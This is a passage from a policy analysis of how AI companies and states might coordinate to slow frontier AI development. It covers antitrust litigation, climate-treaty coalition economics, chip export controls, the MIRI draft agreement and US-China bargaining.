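Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the same law over the September exchange, filing *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They are asking for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

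The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, argue that Amodei proposed the agreement in public, that the others accepted it in public, and that Lehane then confirmed it. They also cite Amodei's statement that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. They argue that Amodei's statement shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

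*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October and that the court had not certified a class. The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be proving that there was an agreement to slow down. The only clear promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September was to admit evaluators, and neither named a slower rate of progress or a date for reaching it. The companies are in an awkward position because vague promises are safer in court but don't restrain anyone.

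### The request for an exemption

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is more than a waiver for conversations would allow. Its headline indicates that the administration regards the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulation at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion.

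A joint slowdown could protect the companies that agree to it. They would set the standards that later entrants had to meet, and large companies can spread the cost of audits over far more revenue than small ones can. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning.

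A real compute cap would serve the leading companies less well, because it would let smaller developers catch up. Amodei also takes some positions that a company trying to protect itself would be expected to avoid. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the federal law to shield companies from liability. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned in November that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself.

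Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a less consistent record. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. The critics' argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because if a few companies write the rules in private, outsiders cannot tell which parts are there for safety and which are there for profit.

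An exemption may be less necessary than either side suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves considerable room for joint safety work. For instance, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, though such a letter does not stop private lawsuits like *Buist*. Sharing test methods or research on controlling AI is much easier to defend than a ceiling on training runs, so a pact's compute limits would most need protection.

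### Separate steps and a limit set by law

A company can legally copy a rival without an agreement between them, as long as it makes its own decision. The two delays announced on 30 November may have come about this way. However, a court can infer an agreement from similar behaviour together with other evidence, such as weeks of private talks.

Separate steps also involve no enforceable promise. They can still help if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. Anthropic's delay gave its rivals some evidence of its intentions while giving up little, and OpenAI responded with a similar step that did the same. Larger steps would give stronger evidence, but the first company to take one would lose more if nobody followed. Nothing so far suggests that this process will lead to a limit that seriously slows research.

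A private pact could contain stronger commitments, but courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Without an antitrust exemption, the companies would lose their one clear advantage over states, which is that courts can enforce their agreements. The White House accord gives the companies a reason to meet, but it does not provide that exemption, because the president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary statement.

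A limit imposed by law avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. They are also allowed to lobby for it together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law would bind Meta and any newcomer operating in the United States, and no company could leave when it saw an advantage in leaving.

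The government has already shown that it can restrain AI companies. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Those measures restricted access to finished models but did not limit training. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass broader restrictions, though Stanton expects the White House to resist.

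An American law would still not cover Chinese companies. The United States would then be the party that had accepted the limit, and it would need some way to bring China in.

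## How an early coalition can bring in outsiders

In the basic stability test, a coalition stops growing because an outsider gains more by staying out. If the United States accepted a compute limit first, China would need another reason to join. The members could penalise outsiders, make their own promises conditional on promises from others, or start by recruiting the countries the rest would follow. Economists have worked out when each of these approaches succeeds, mostly for climate agreements.

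### Nordhaus's climate club

In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would each keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon it took to make them. Even a government that did not care about the climate would then have a reason to join.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, minimum carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, any club that lasted did little more than its members would have done alone. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or 3% brought in nearly every region. At $50 it took about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff left the club well short of full membership.

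The cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price. If the marginal cost of cutting emissions rises in a straight line, doubling the carbon price doubles both the amount a country cuts and the average cost of each tonne, so membership costs four times as much. The tariff still costs an outsider the same. A club can therefore enforce a moderate commitment with a small penalty, but needs a far larger one to enforce a strict commitment.

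The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest real example of this. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from producing these goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the money. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, though it may have had other reasons too.

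The European charge is still a much weaker penalty than Nordhaus's tariff, because it covers few goods and depends on their carbon content. Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour compared the two approaches in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), using a model of world trade across many countries and industries. In the model, border taxes based on carbon content did little to reduce world emissions, because most emissions come from things that never cross a border. Using tariffs to punish countries for staying out worked far better, although the result depended heavily on which countries founded the club.

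### When a penalty invites retaliation

Members will impose a penalty only if it leaves them better off than doing nothing. In Nordhaus's model, large importers gain slightly from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business. But the outsiders in his model don't retaliate. He wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation, but they have not done so.

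In 2012, retaliation led the EU to back down from charging foreign airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe. The charge would have cost the airlines little, but China held up Airbus orders worth billions, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to pay. By November the EU had suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs with outsiders avoided this problem because the trade was small and the ban protected members from leakage. In a 1997 model, Barrett showed that a credible threat to stop trading with outsiders can keep every country in a treaty.

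The United States and China have already imposed trade penalties on each other. In autumn 2025, Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. On 30 October both sides suspended their measures, which TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a freeze-for-freeze agreement. Less than six weeks later, President Trump allowed American companies to sell high-end AI chips to China for 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to fear of disrupted trade.

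A penalty is most credible when the outsider needs the members more than they need the outsider. That would be true of almost every country facing the United States and China together, but not of either of those two facing the other.

### Promises that take effect together

A minimum participation rule lets a country sign early without risk, since it doesn't have to act until enough others have joined. If the treaty can't take effect without a particular country, that country also gains nothing by waiting, because there is no treaty to free ride on until it signs.

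In the earlier example with ten countries, each earns 3,800 with no treaty and 20,000 if all ten cooperate. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if seven countries sign. Each of the seven earns 11,000 and would earn only 3,800 by refusing, so all seven sign. The other three stay out and earn 20,600. The rule raises the stable number of signatories from three to seven, but every country would still prefer to be one of the three outsiders.

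Requiring all ten signatures would remove that temptation, but then any country could block the treaty. Suppose each has a 5% chance of refusing for some domestic reason that has nothing to do with the payoffs:

| Signatures required | Share of the possible gain if the treaty takes effect | Chance that it does | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 8 | 76% | 99% | 75% |
| 9 | 89% | 91% | 81% |
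| 10 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Nine is the best number here. The figures are based on the assumption that the countries give up if they fall short, although they might well sign a smaller treaty instead.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 set a very strict condition for taking effect. All 44 named countries, each of which had nuclear reactors when the treaty was negotiated, must ratify it. Thirty years later it is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, the United States and China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The condition did protect countries from being bound while a rival remained free to test. Most countries stopped testing anyway, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced a nuclear test. So the treaty may have helped establish a norm against testing even though it never took effect.

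A compute limit that takes effect only once both the United States and China ratify it would answer the most common American objection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." If he meant that literally, the United States could ratify such a limit and give up nothing until China ratified it too. Beijing would then have to say openly whether it would pause. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the objection misjudges China, which lacks the capability to win the race if America paces itself.

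But a conditional signature doesn't slow AI until the condition is met. The nuclear test ban could wait for decades because the nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing, whereas frontier AI developers are still scaling up.

Harstad describes a gentler kind of pressure, in which the members start without the absentee but sign only for a short first term. In his climate model, countries that expect to renegotiate soon invest less in clean technology, because those that have invested most will have to accept the tightest limits next time. Everyone loses from this, including the absentee. If the absentee joins, the members prefer a long agreement and invest more, so it loses more by staying out than it would if they had signed a long treaty without it. An AI coalition could similarly accept a limit for one year and renew it only if China joined. The pressure on China would come from the prospect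 of American developers racing again, so it would work only if China feared that race more than it wanted to use the year to catch up.

### Tipping

In the standard model, each new member makes joining less attractive to the next. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther consider the opposite case, in which joining becomes more attractive as others join. This case has two stable outcomes, one where nobody joins and one where everybody does. A small group, which they call a tipping set, can move the world from the first to the second, because once its members join, joining is best for everyone else.

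A trade ban can create this situation. Take ten countries again, with a cut that costs each 4 and brings it a benefit of 1, so that joining costs 3 on balance. Suppose members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders, and that trade with each partner is worth 1:

| Others already in | Trade gained by joining | Trade lost by joining | Net cost of the cut | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
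| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | −6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If fewer than six countries join, the ban hurts members more than outsiders, and the coalition collapses. Once at least six have joined, the rest benefit from joining too. A treaty like this needs a minimum participation rule of seven, so that the ban starts only when each member has six partners. Barrett's 1997 model needs such a rule for the same reason.

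The number can be much smaller if some countries matter more. Suppose two of the ten are so large that trade with each is worth 5 to every small country. If both join, the first small country to follow gains trade worth 10, loses trade worth 7 with the other small countries, and pays 3 for the cut, so it breaks even. The next one comes out ahead, which makes the two large countries a tipping set.

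MIRI expects roughly this for AI. It argues that a coalition including the United States and China could probably attract nearly all other states because of the two countries' influence and lead in the technology. The example supports that argument as long as both countries want to join. But it doesn't show how to persuade them, and it gives a coalition of small countries a reason not to begin with a trade ban.

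### Who controls the supply of chips

A trade penalty for AI would most naturally use chips, since a handful of companies in friendly countries control most stages of production:

| Stage | Leading companies | Governments with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
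| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

The American government can reach most of the other stages too, because its export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. But it relies on allied governments to enforce the rules, and those allies' companies lose sales.

A coalition gets different kinds of leverage from controlling chips and controlling chipmaking machines. Losing access to new chips affects a country within months, but the country can keep using the chips it has and may start to make its own. Making them is much harder without the machines. China makes its own AI chips but has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines.

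Belfield proposes turning this into a club of states called a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries with a certificate could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear power while checking for weapons programmes. The work would begin with a serial number for every chip and random audits.

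The United States came close to forming a chip club in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies got unrestricted access to chips, most countries faced limits, and China and some others were banned. The United States and its allies accepted no limits on their own compute, so the rule was not a compute pact. The Trump administration repealed it that May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, and using chips to strike deals with countries that lean towards neither the United States nor China.

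American policy since then has been less consistent. In January 2026 the government began licensing some advanced chips for China case by case, and within weeks it put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips, according to the think tank CEPA. In August, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reported that Washington had greatly relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates and that it was unclear what the United States got in return. A government that already has the chips has less reason to sign a compute limit to get them.

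### What else members could share or withhold

To attract outsiders, a coalition must offer a benefit that outsiders want and members can withhold. In a compute pact, the benefit must also be compatible with the limit. Chips easily meet the first two conditions, but every chip a new member receives adds to the computing power that inspectors must monitor.

Access to the best models may be a better reward. Members could use them over the internet without receiving the underlying files, and the supplier could end access for any member that cheated. In a scenario that Scher and Thiergart describe, the United States develops a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two countries agree that China will monitor a slowdown in America, and China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. A government might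 still hesitate to build its economy on a service that a rival can cut off.

Access to Chinese models has so far given countries little reason to join a coalition, because anyone can download the models. That may be changing. In *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, Hsu cites reports that Chinese authorities have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some of their models. If the United States and China formed a pact and sold access to their models only to its members, other countries would have few good alternatives beyond the open models they had already downloaded.

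Safety research is a poor reward for joining. If an outsider's AI could endanger everyone, members are safer when the outsider has their best safety methods, so a threat to withhold them would be hard to believe.

Security guarantees could help keep allies that depend on American protection, such as Japan and South Korea, complying with export controls. China wouldn't want an American guarantee, but it might value a promise that the United States would not use a lead in AI to attack it. That promise would be very hard to verify.

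### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft agreement combines several of these mechanisms. MIRI is a Californian institute that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

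| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |

The prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared and monitored sites. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make small training runs dangerous.

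Under the draft, non-members would fare much worse than under Nordhaus's club. Only members could own or operate AI chips powerful enough to be dangerous if unsupervised, or the factories that make them. The coalition would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members and could add economic sanctions. If an outsider still worked towards superintelligence, members could take other action to disrupt that work. Members would keep supervised access to AI infrastructure, and the draft also suggests offering them security benefits.

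MIRI is so strict because it expects those outside a pause to catch up. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next country would probably take a couple of years. An agreement meant to last for decades therefore has to stop everyone.

The penalty would be highly credible against most states, because they depend on chips that the coalition controls and members would be protecting themselves by cutting off the supply. It would be much less credible against a founder that left. Neither China nor the United States could easily disrupt the other's data centres without risking a war between nuclear powers. MIRI acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Its draft is a plan for bringing in the rest of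 the world after those two countries have signed, and their signatures are the hardest to get.

### Trading chip limits for China's signature

Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had already argued for collaboration in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. The later essay adds the threat, and restricting chips is the obvious way to carry it out.

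The following example shows what throttling could change. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and losing it 2, while a catastrophe leaves both sides with nothing. A race has a 40% chance of catastrophe and a pact 10%. China has a 40% chance of winning an open race but only a 10% chance if the United States throttles it:

| Outcome | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Open race | 3.1 | 4.1 |
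| Throttled race | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Pact that keeps China second | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Pact with equal shares | 5.4 | 5.4 |

China would refuse second place if the alternative were an open race, as the essay predicts. It would accept second place, but only narrowly, if the alternative were throttling. But both sides would gain from an equal pact even without that threat, so a deal does not require throttling, which mainly improves the terms for the United States.

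It also creates a new problem, because an equal pact is worth 5.4 to the United States and a throttled race 5.5, so a government that could throttle China might decide to keep doing it. Both countries would still prefer some deals to a throttled race, such as one worth 6 to the United States and 4.8 to China, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would lift the restrictions afterwards.

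Anthropic wants to use the same controls for a different purpose. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the company and many others who favour tight controls argue that the United States can accept a slowdown only if controls slow China as well. The government would then have to keep the controls throughout the slowdown, so it couldn't also offer to lift them in exchange for China's signature.

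In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose leaving export controls out of the talks and holding a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. This is much easier to arrange and might build some trust, but it gives China no reason to accept a compute limit.

### A coalition opened by European states

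European states could start a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. In the most ambitious version, France, Britain, the EU or any other willing states would found it and let any country join. An international body would eventually hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites. The founders would announce early which developments elsewhere they would consider threatening enough to act against, hoping to change minds in the countries that resisted.

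Europe is in a weak position because it has little AI development of its own to give up. Its strongest source of leverage is ASML. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying machines and spare parts to TSMC, the world's output of advanced chips would eventually fall. But Europe buys chips from the same factories, and ASML depends on American suppliers for essential parts. The United States could retaliate quickly, so the threat would be hard to believe. A threat to interfere with American or Chinese data centres would be even less believable.

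In the tipping example, a few small countries that stop trading with everyone else only hurt themselves. A European coalition would do better to keep its trade open at first and sign a limit that takes full effect when the United States and China join. Until then, it could test inspections on its own data centres. Two large powers that distrust each other might also find it easier to accept rules and inspectors that neither had supplied.

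### Whether denying chips speeds up China's own supply

The main objection to using chips as leverage is that restricting sales destroys that leverage. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have to buy Chinese ones. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the worry that this guarantees Chinese chipmakers a captive home market and pushes China towards self-sufficiency.

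China is still far from self-sufficient in advanced chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith, who favours strict controls, put Huawei's production for the year at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1–2% of the American side's 6.89 million or so. He adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Chinese developers have considerably more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use imported, smuggled and rented chips.

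Rhodium Group's note of 2 December 2026 projects how the gap could develop. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington lets them rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it cracks down on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200:

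| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In a rough test using Rhodium Group's projections, denying chips does not backfire by 2030. If the objection is entirely right, Chinese production grows slowly under looser controls and fast under tighter ones. The gap in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, but tighter controls keep it wider in the years before. If Chinese production grows at the same speed under either policy, tighter controls leave a wider gap in 2030, whether that growth is slow or fast.

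Using chips as leverage could still backfire later. A China that made plenty of its own chips in 2030 would have less to fear from a threat to cut off foreign ones, even if the United States had five times as much computing power. An early coalition that wants to use chips to win China's signature therefore has limited time. The projections are scenarios and do not measure how Chinese companies respond to controls.

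Recent events suggest that selling chips to China would not stop its drive for independence either. Beijing held back imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington approved them, and FDD noted reports that it would also exclude American chips from its subsidy programmes. American security conditions on the buyers also hindered sales, according to Reuters reporting quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the broad American controls of 2022, although those controls probably made the effort more urgent.

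In November 2026, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. The equipment controls probably hold it back more than chip sales do. Huawei has plenty of customers in a captive market, but it can't supply them all without better chipmaking equipment. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which advocates banning sales of both chips and equipment, puts Chinese chips at least one generation behind.

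That November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Rhodium Group describes a measure that stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres and requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling. Rhodium still expects American policy to stay muddled, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. The United States has now tightened, loosened and again tightened its rules in little more than a year, which makes it harder for China to believe either a threat to deny chips or a promise to supply them.

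The other half of the objection, that denial hardens the rivalry, is harder to test. Chinese state media already interpret American calls for restraint as attempts to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both the calls to slow down and the opposition to them that way. If Chinese leaders agree, an American threat to hold back their industry could strengthen officials who want no deal at all.

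A simulation offers some support for this. *GPS-Bench* (2026) had AI models play 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the chip controls of 2022. The players formed 77 coalitions, and none included both American and Chinese players. The player representing China's government even wanted to keep the controls, because they justified its push for self-reliance. This is weak evidence about real governments, since language models in these roles may simply repeat what commentators have written. The simulation also had no compute pact for the players to join, and China's choice could depend on whether the threat came with an offer it wanted.

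## A strict agreement among few first, or a weak one among many

Before an early coalition can recruit anyone, its founders have to decide how much to ask of each other. A strict limit restrains each member more but gives outsiders more reason to stay out. A mild limit is easier to join but may not restrain anybody. The case for a small, strict start has four premises:

1. A few parties can agree on stricter terms than many can.
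2. Their pact will last.
3. The rules they write will shape any wider treaty.
4. Delay is costly.

### Whether fewer parties agree on more

In the standard coalition model, identical countries agree on stricter terms as more of them join, because each member counts the benefit to all the others. A small group agrees on stricter terms than a large one only if its members are more willing to accept them than the countries they leave out.

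Harstad compares a strict treaty among keen countries with a mild one that reluctant countries would also accept. Suppose each unit of cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and costs the country making the cuts half the square of the number of units. If three keen countries each cut 2 units, each has a net gain of 2. They would do better by cutting only 1 unit each if that persuaded even one reluctant country to do the same. If the reluctant countries would accept only half a unit, at least three would have to join for the keen countries to do better than under the strict treaty. If they would accept only a quarter of a unit, at least seven would have to join.

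The keen countries could also keep their own cuts at 2 units and let the others cut less, much as the Montreal Protocol required less of developing countries.

For AI, which countries are reluctant matters more than how many. The United States and China have most of the computing power, and neither government has offered to limit it. The states most willing to sign might agree to a very strict limit because they have little frontier development to give up.

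### How modest terms can achieve more

In 2008, the economists Michael Finus and Stefan Maus showed that a treaty can achieve more by asking for less. In Harstad's version of their argument, each member gives the other members' benefits a weight w when it sets its own cut. At w = 1, members cooperate fully, as the standard model assumes. At w = 0, each looks after itself. A coalition of k members is stable only if

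k ≤ 1 + 2/w

Full cooperation therefore stops at three members, but five will stay if w is 0.5. A lower w reduces each member's cut, while a larger membership raises it again, because each member has more partners to consider. At the largest stable size, the two effects cancel out. Each member of the modest coalition then cuts as much as each member of the strict coalition of three, and there are more of them:

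| Players | Weight w at which all sign | Share of the possible gain, strict pact of three | Share, modest pact of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 12% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.12% | 4% |

Once the terms are weak enough for everyone to sign, weakening them further only makes the cuts smaller. Two governments would both sign at w = 1, so lowering w to 0.5 would lose them a quarter of the gain without adding a signatory. The case for weaker terms is better among the five largest American developers, since a strict pact would include only three of them.

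The result assumes that the members will keep their commitments modest. Once all ten countries in the table had joined, they would gain by switching to full cooperation, but a country that expected the switch might never have joined.

The bargaining procedure could help keep the terms modest. Under pledge-and-review, which the Paris Agreement uses, each country writes its own pledge. In Harstad's model, even a selfish country pledges a little more than it would do anyway, because it is unsure whether the others will accept and ratify the deal and wants to make them more likely to. The resulting cuts fall between no cooperation and full cooperation.

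Harstad uses this to explain why governments replaced Kyoto's negotiated targets with Paris's pledges. Broad, shallow treaties do better when many countries are worth attracting and few would join regardless of the terms. By 2015, several developing countries had become large emitters, and some of Kyoto's original members were no longer willing to accept a target. Frontier AI meets only the second condition, because hardly any parties would join regardless of the terms and very few are worth attracting.

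A weak agreement among many also depends on small cuts adding up. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a cap that every developer accepts because it barely affects their plans may still allow any of them to build that system.

Mild terms do have an advantage when cheating is hard to detect. Suppose countries value next year's earnings at 90% of this year's, and cooperation ends for good once anyone notices a violation. By Harstad's formula, a 10% chance of detection each year can sustain cuts at w = 0.95, close to full cooperation. A 5% chance sustains only 0.62, and a 2% chance 0.31. So even two governments willing to sign a strict limit might have to start with a milder one until their inspectors were more likely to detect violations. Permanent collapse is a generous assumption, for the reasons Barrett gave, so the true values of w would probably be lower.

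### Admitting members in sequence

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that the trade-off between depth and breadth is weaker than it seems, because a treaty need not admit every state at once. If the most willing states start the treaty and admit the others in order of willingness, the full group can end up cooperating more deeply than if all of them had founded it together.

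For example, suppose five states would ideally make cuts of 10, 9, 6, 5 and 4 units, and each would accept up to 5 units more than its ideal to get the benefits of membership. If all five write the treaty by majority vote, the cut is 6, the middle state's ideal. If the two states that want the deepest cuts go first, they can settle on 9. The other three still prefer joining at 9 to staying out, so all five end up in a treaty that is 50% stricter.

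If loosening the limit takes four votes out of five, the two founders can block it. If it takes only three, the newcomers can join and then vote the cut down to 6.

The newcomers must also want something that only members get. The European Union grew from six founders to 27 members while requiring each newcomer to adopt its existing laws, but it had a large market to offer. A compute limit protects outsiders too, so its founders would need to add a penalty for staying out or a benefit reserved for members. Amodei's plan to begin with democratic countries and approach authoritarian ones later would need one too.

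Starting with the most willing states also leaves the most reluctant one until last. This does little harm if that state is small, but if it is China or the United States, the founders may spend years refining an agreement that leaves out much of the danger.

*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) gives a different reason to expect growth. In its model, countries can join or leave at any moment and pay into a stock of a public good, and members give each other's benefits a weight between 0 and 1, like w above. Membership rises over time if the game has a fixed end date and stays constant if it doesn't.

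A simplified version with made-up numbers reproduces this pattern. Ten countries share a project that lasts 20 years. Each contribution costs 4 and brings every country 0.1 for each remaining year. The stable coalition is the smallest one whose members find contributing worthwhile:

| Year | Benefit of a contribution to each country | Members at w = 1 | Members at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
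| 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 8 | None |
| 18 | 0.2 | None | None |

The looser agreement attracts more members and, although it ends sooner, produces about 40% more total net benefit if every member contributes at the same steady rate and nobody discounts the future. Colombo and colleagues likewise find that loose, short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than strict, long-lived ones.

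But in this version the coalition grows because each contribution is worth less as the end approaches, so it takes more partners to make one worthwhile. The early members' success doesn't draw others in, so the model gives little support to the hope that a small compute pact would attract more members by succeeding. Colombo and colleagues also point to a 2007 model by Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph in which membership falls over time as pollution accumulates, so founders can't tell from theory alone whether to expect growth.

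### How long the first agreement should run

The tactic of signing for only a short first term when an expected member stays away comes from a 2016 model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini. It relies on countries investing less in clean technology before new talks, which they can do because the treaty limits only their emissions.

For the threat of a short term to keep a coalition of m countries together, it has to hurt the absentee enough, and the others have to be willing to carry it out. Let r be the cost of clean technology relative to the cost of using less energy, and δ the value of next period's earnings relative to this period's. When r is greater than δ, a country prefers joining to staying out for one period only if

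m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(r − δ)

When r is smaller than δ, it prefers joining whatever the size. The others prefer a short agreement to a long one without the absentee only if

m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((r + δ)/(r + 1)))

With δ at 0.9, the two conditions give these limits:

| Relative cost of technology, r | Largest coalition a country would rather join | Largest coalition that would wait for it | Largest stable coalition |
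|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Any size | 22 | 22 |
| 0.5 | Any size | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 21 | 40 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 220 | 3 |

If technology is expensive, countries invest little anyway, so the threat of a short agreement has no effect. If it is cheap, a short agreement sacrifices so much investment that a very large coalition would rather go ahead without one country. Harstad also reports that when Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach later changed the order of the moves so that a short agreement no longer discouraged investment, the stable coalition was small again.

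A solar farm makes a tight emission limit easier to bear, but chips and large data centres make a tight compute limit harder to accept and easier to break. They may also improve their owner's bargaining position if the next treaty bases each party's allowance on what it already has. Members of a one-year pact would therefore have reason to spend the year overinvesting in data centres, adding to the computing capacity they are trying to control.

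China might fear a year of American construction, but both countries would be building, and both would reach the next talks with more computing power to give up. Harstad notes that a self-enforcing climate treaty may have to limit "brown technology", such as drilling equipment, because having it makes emitting more tempting. The same reasoning supports capping new chips from the start, even in a short first agreement.

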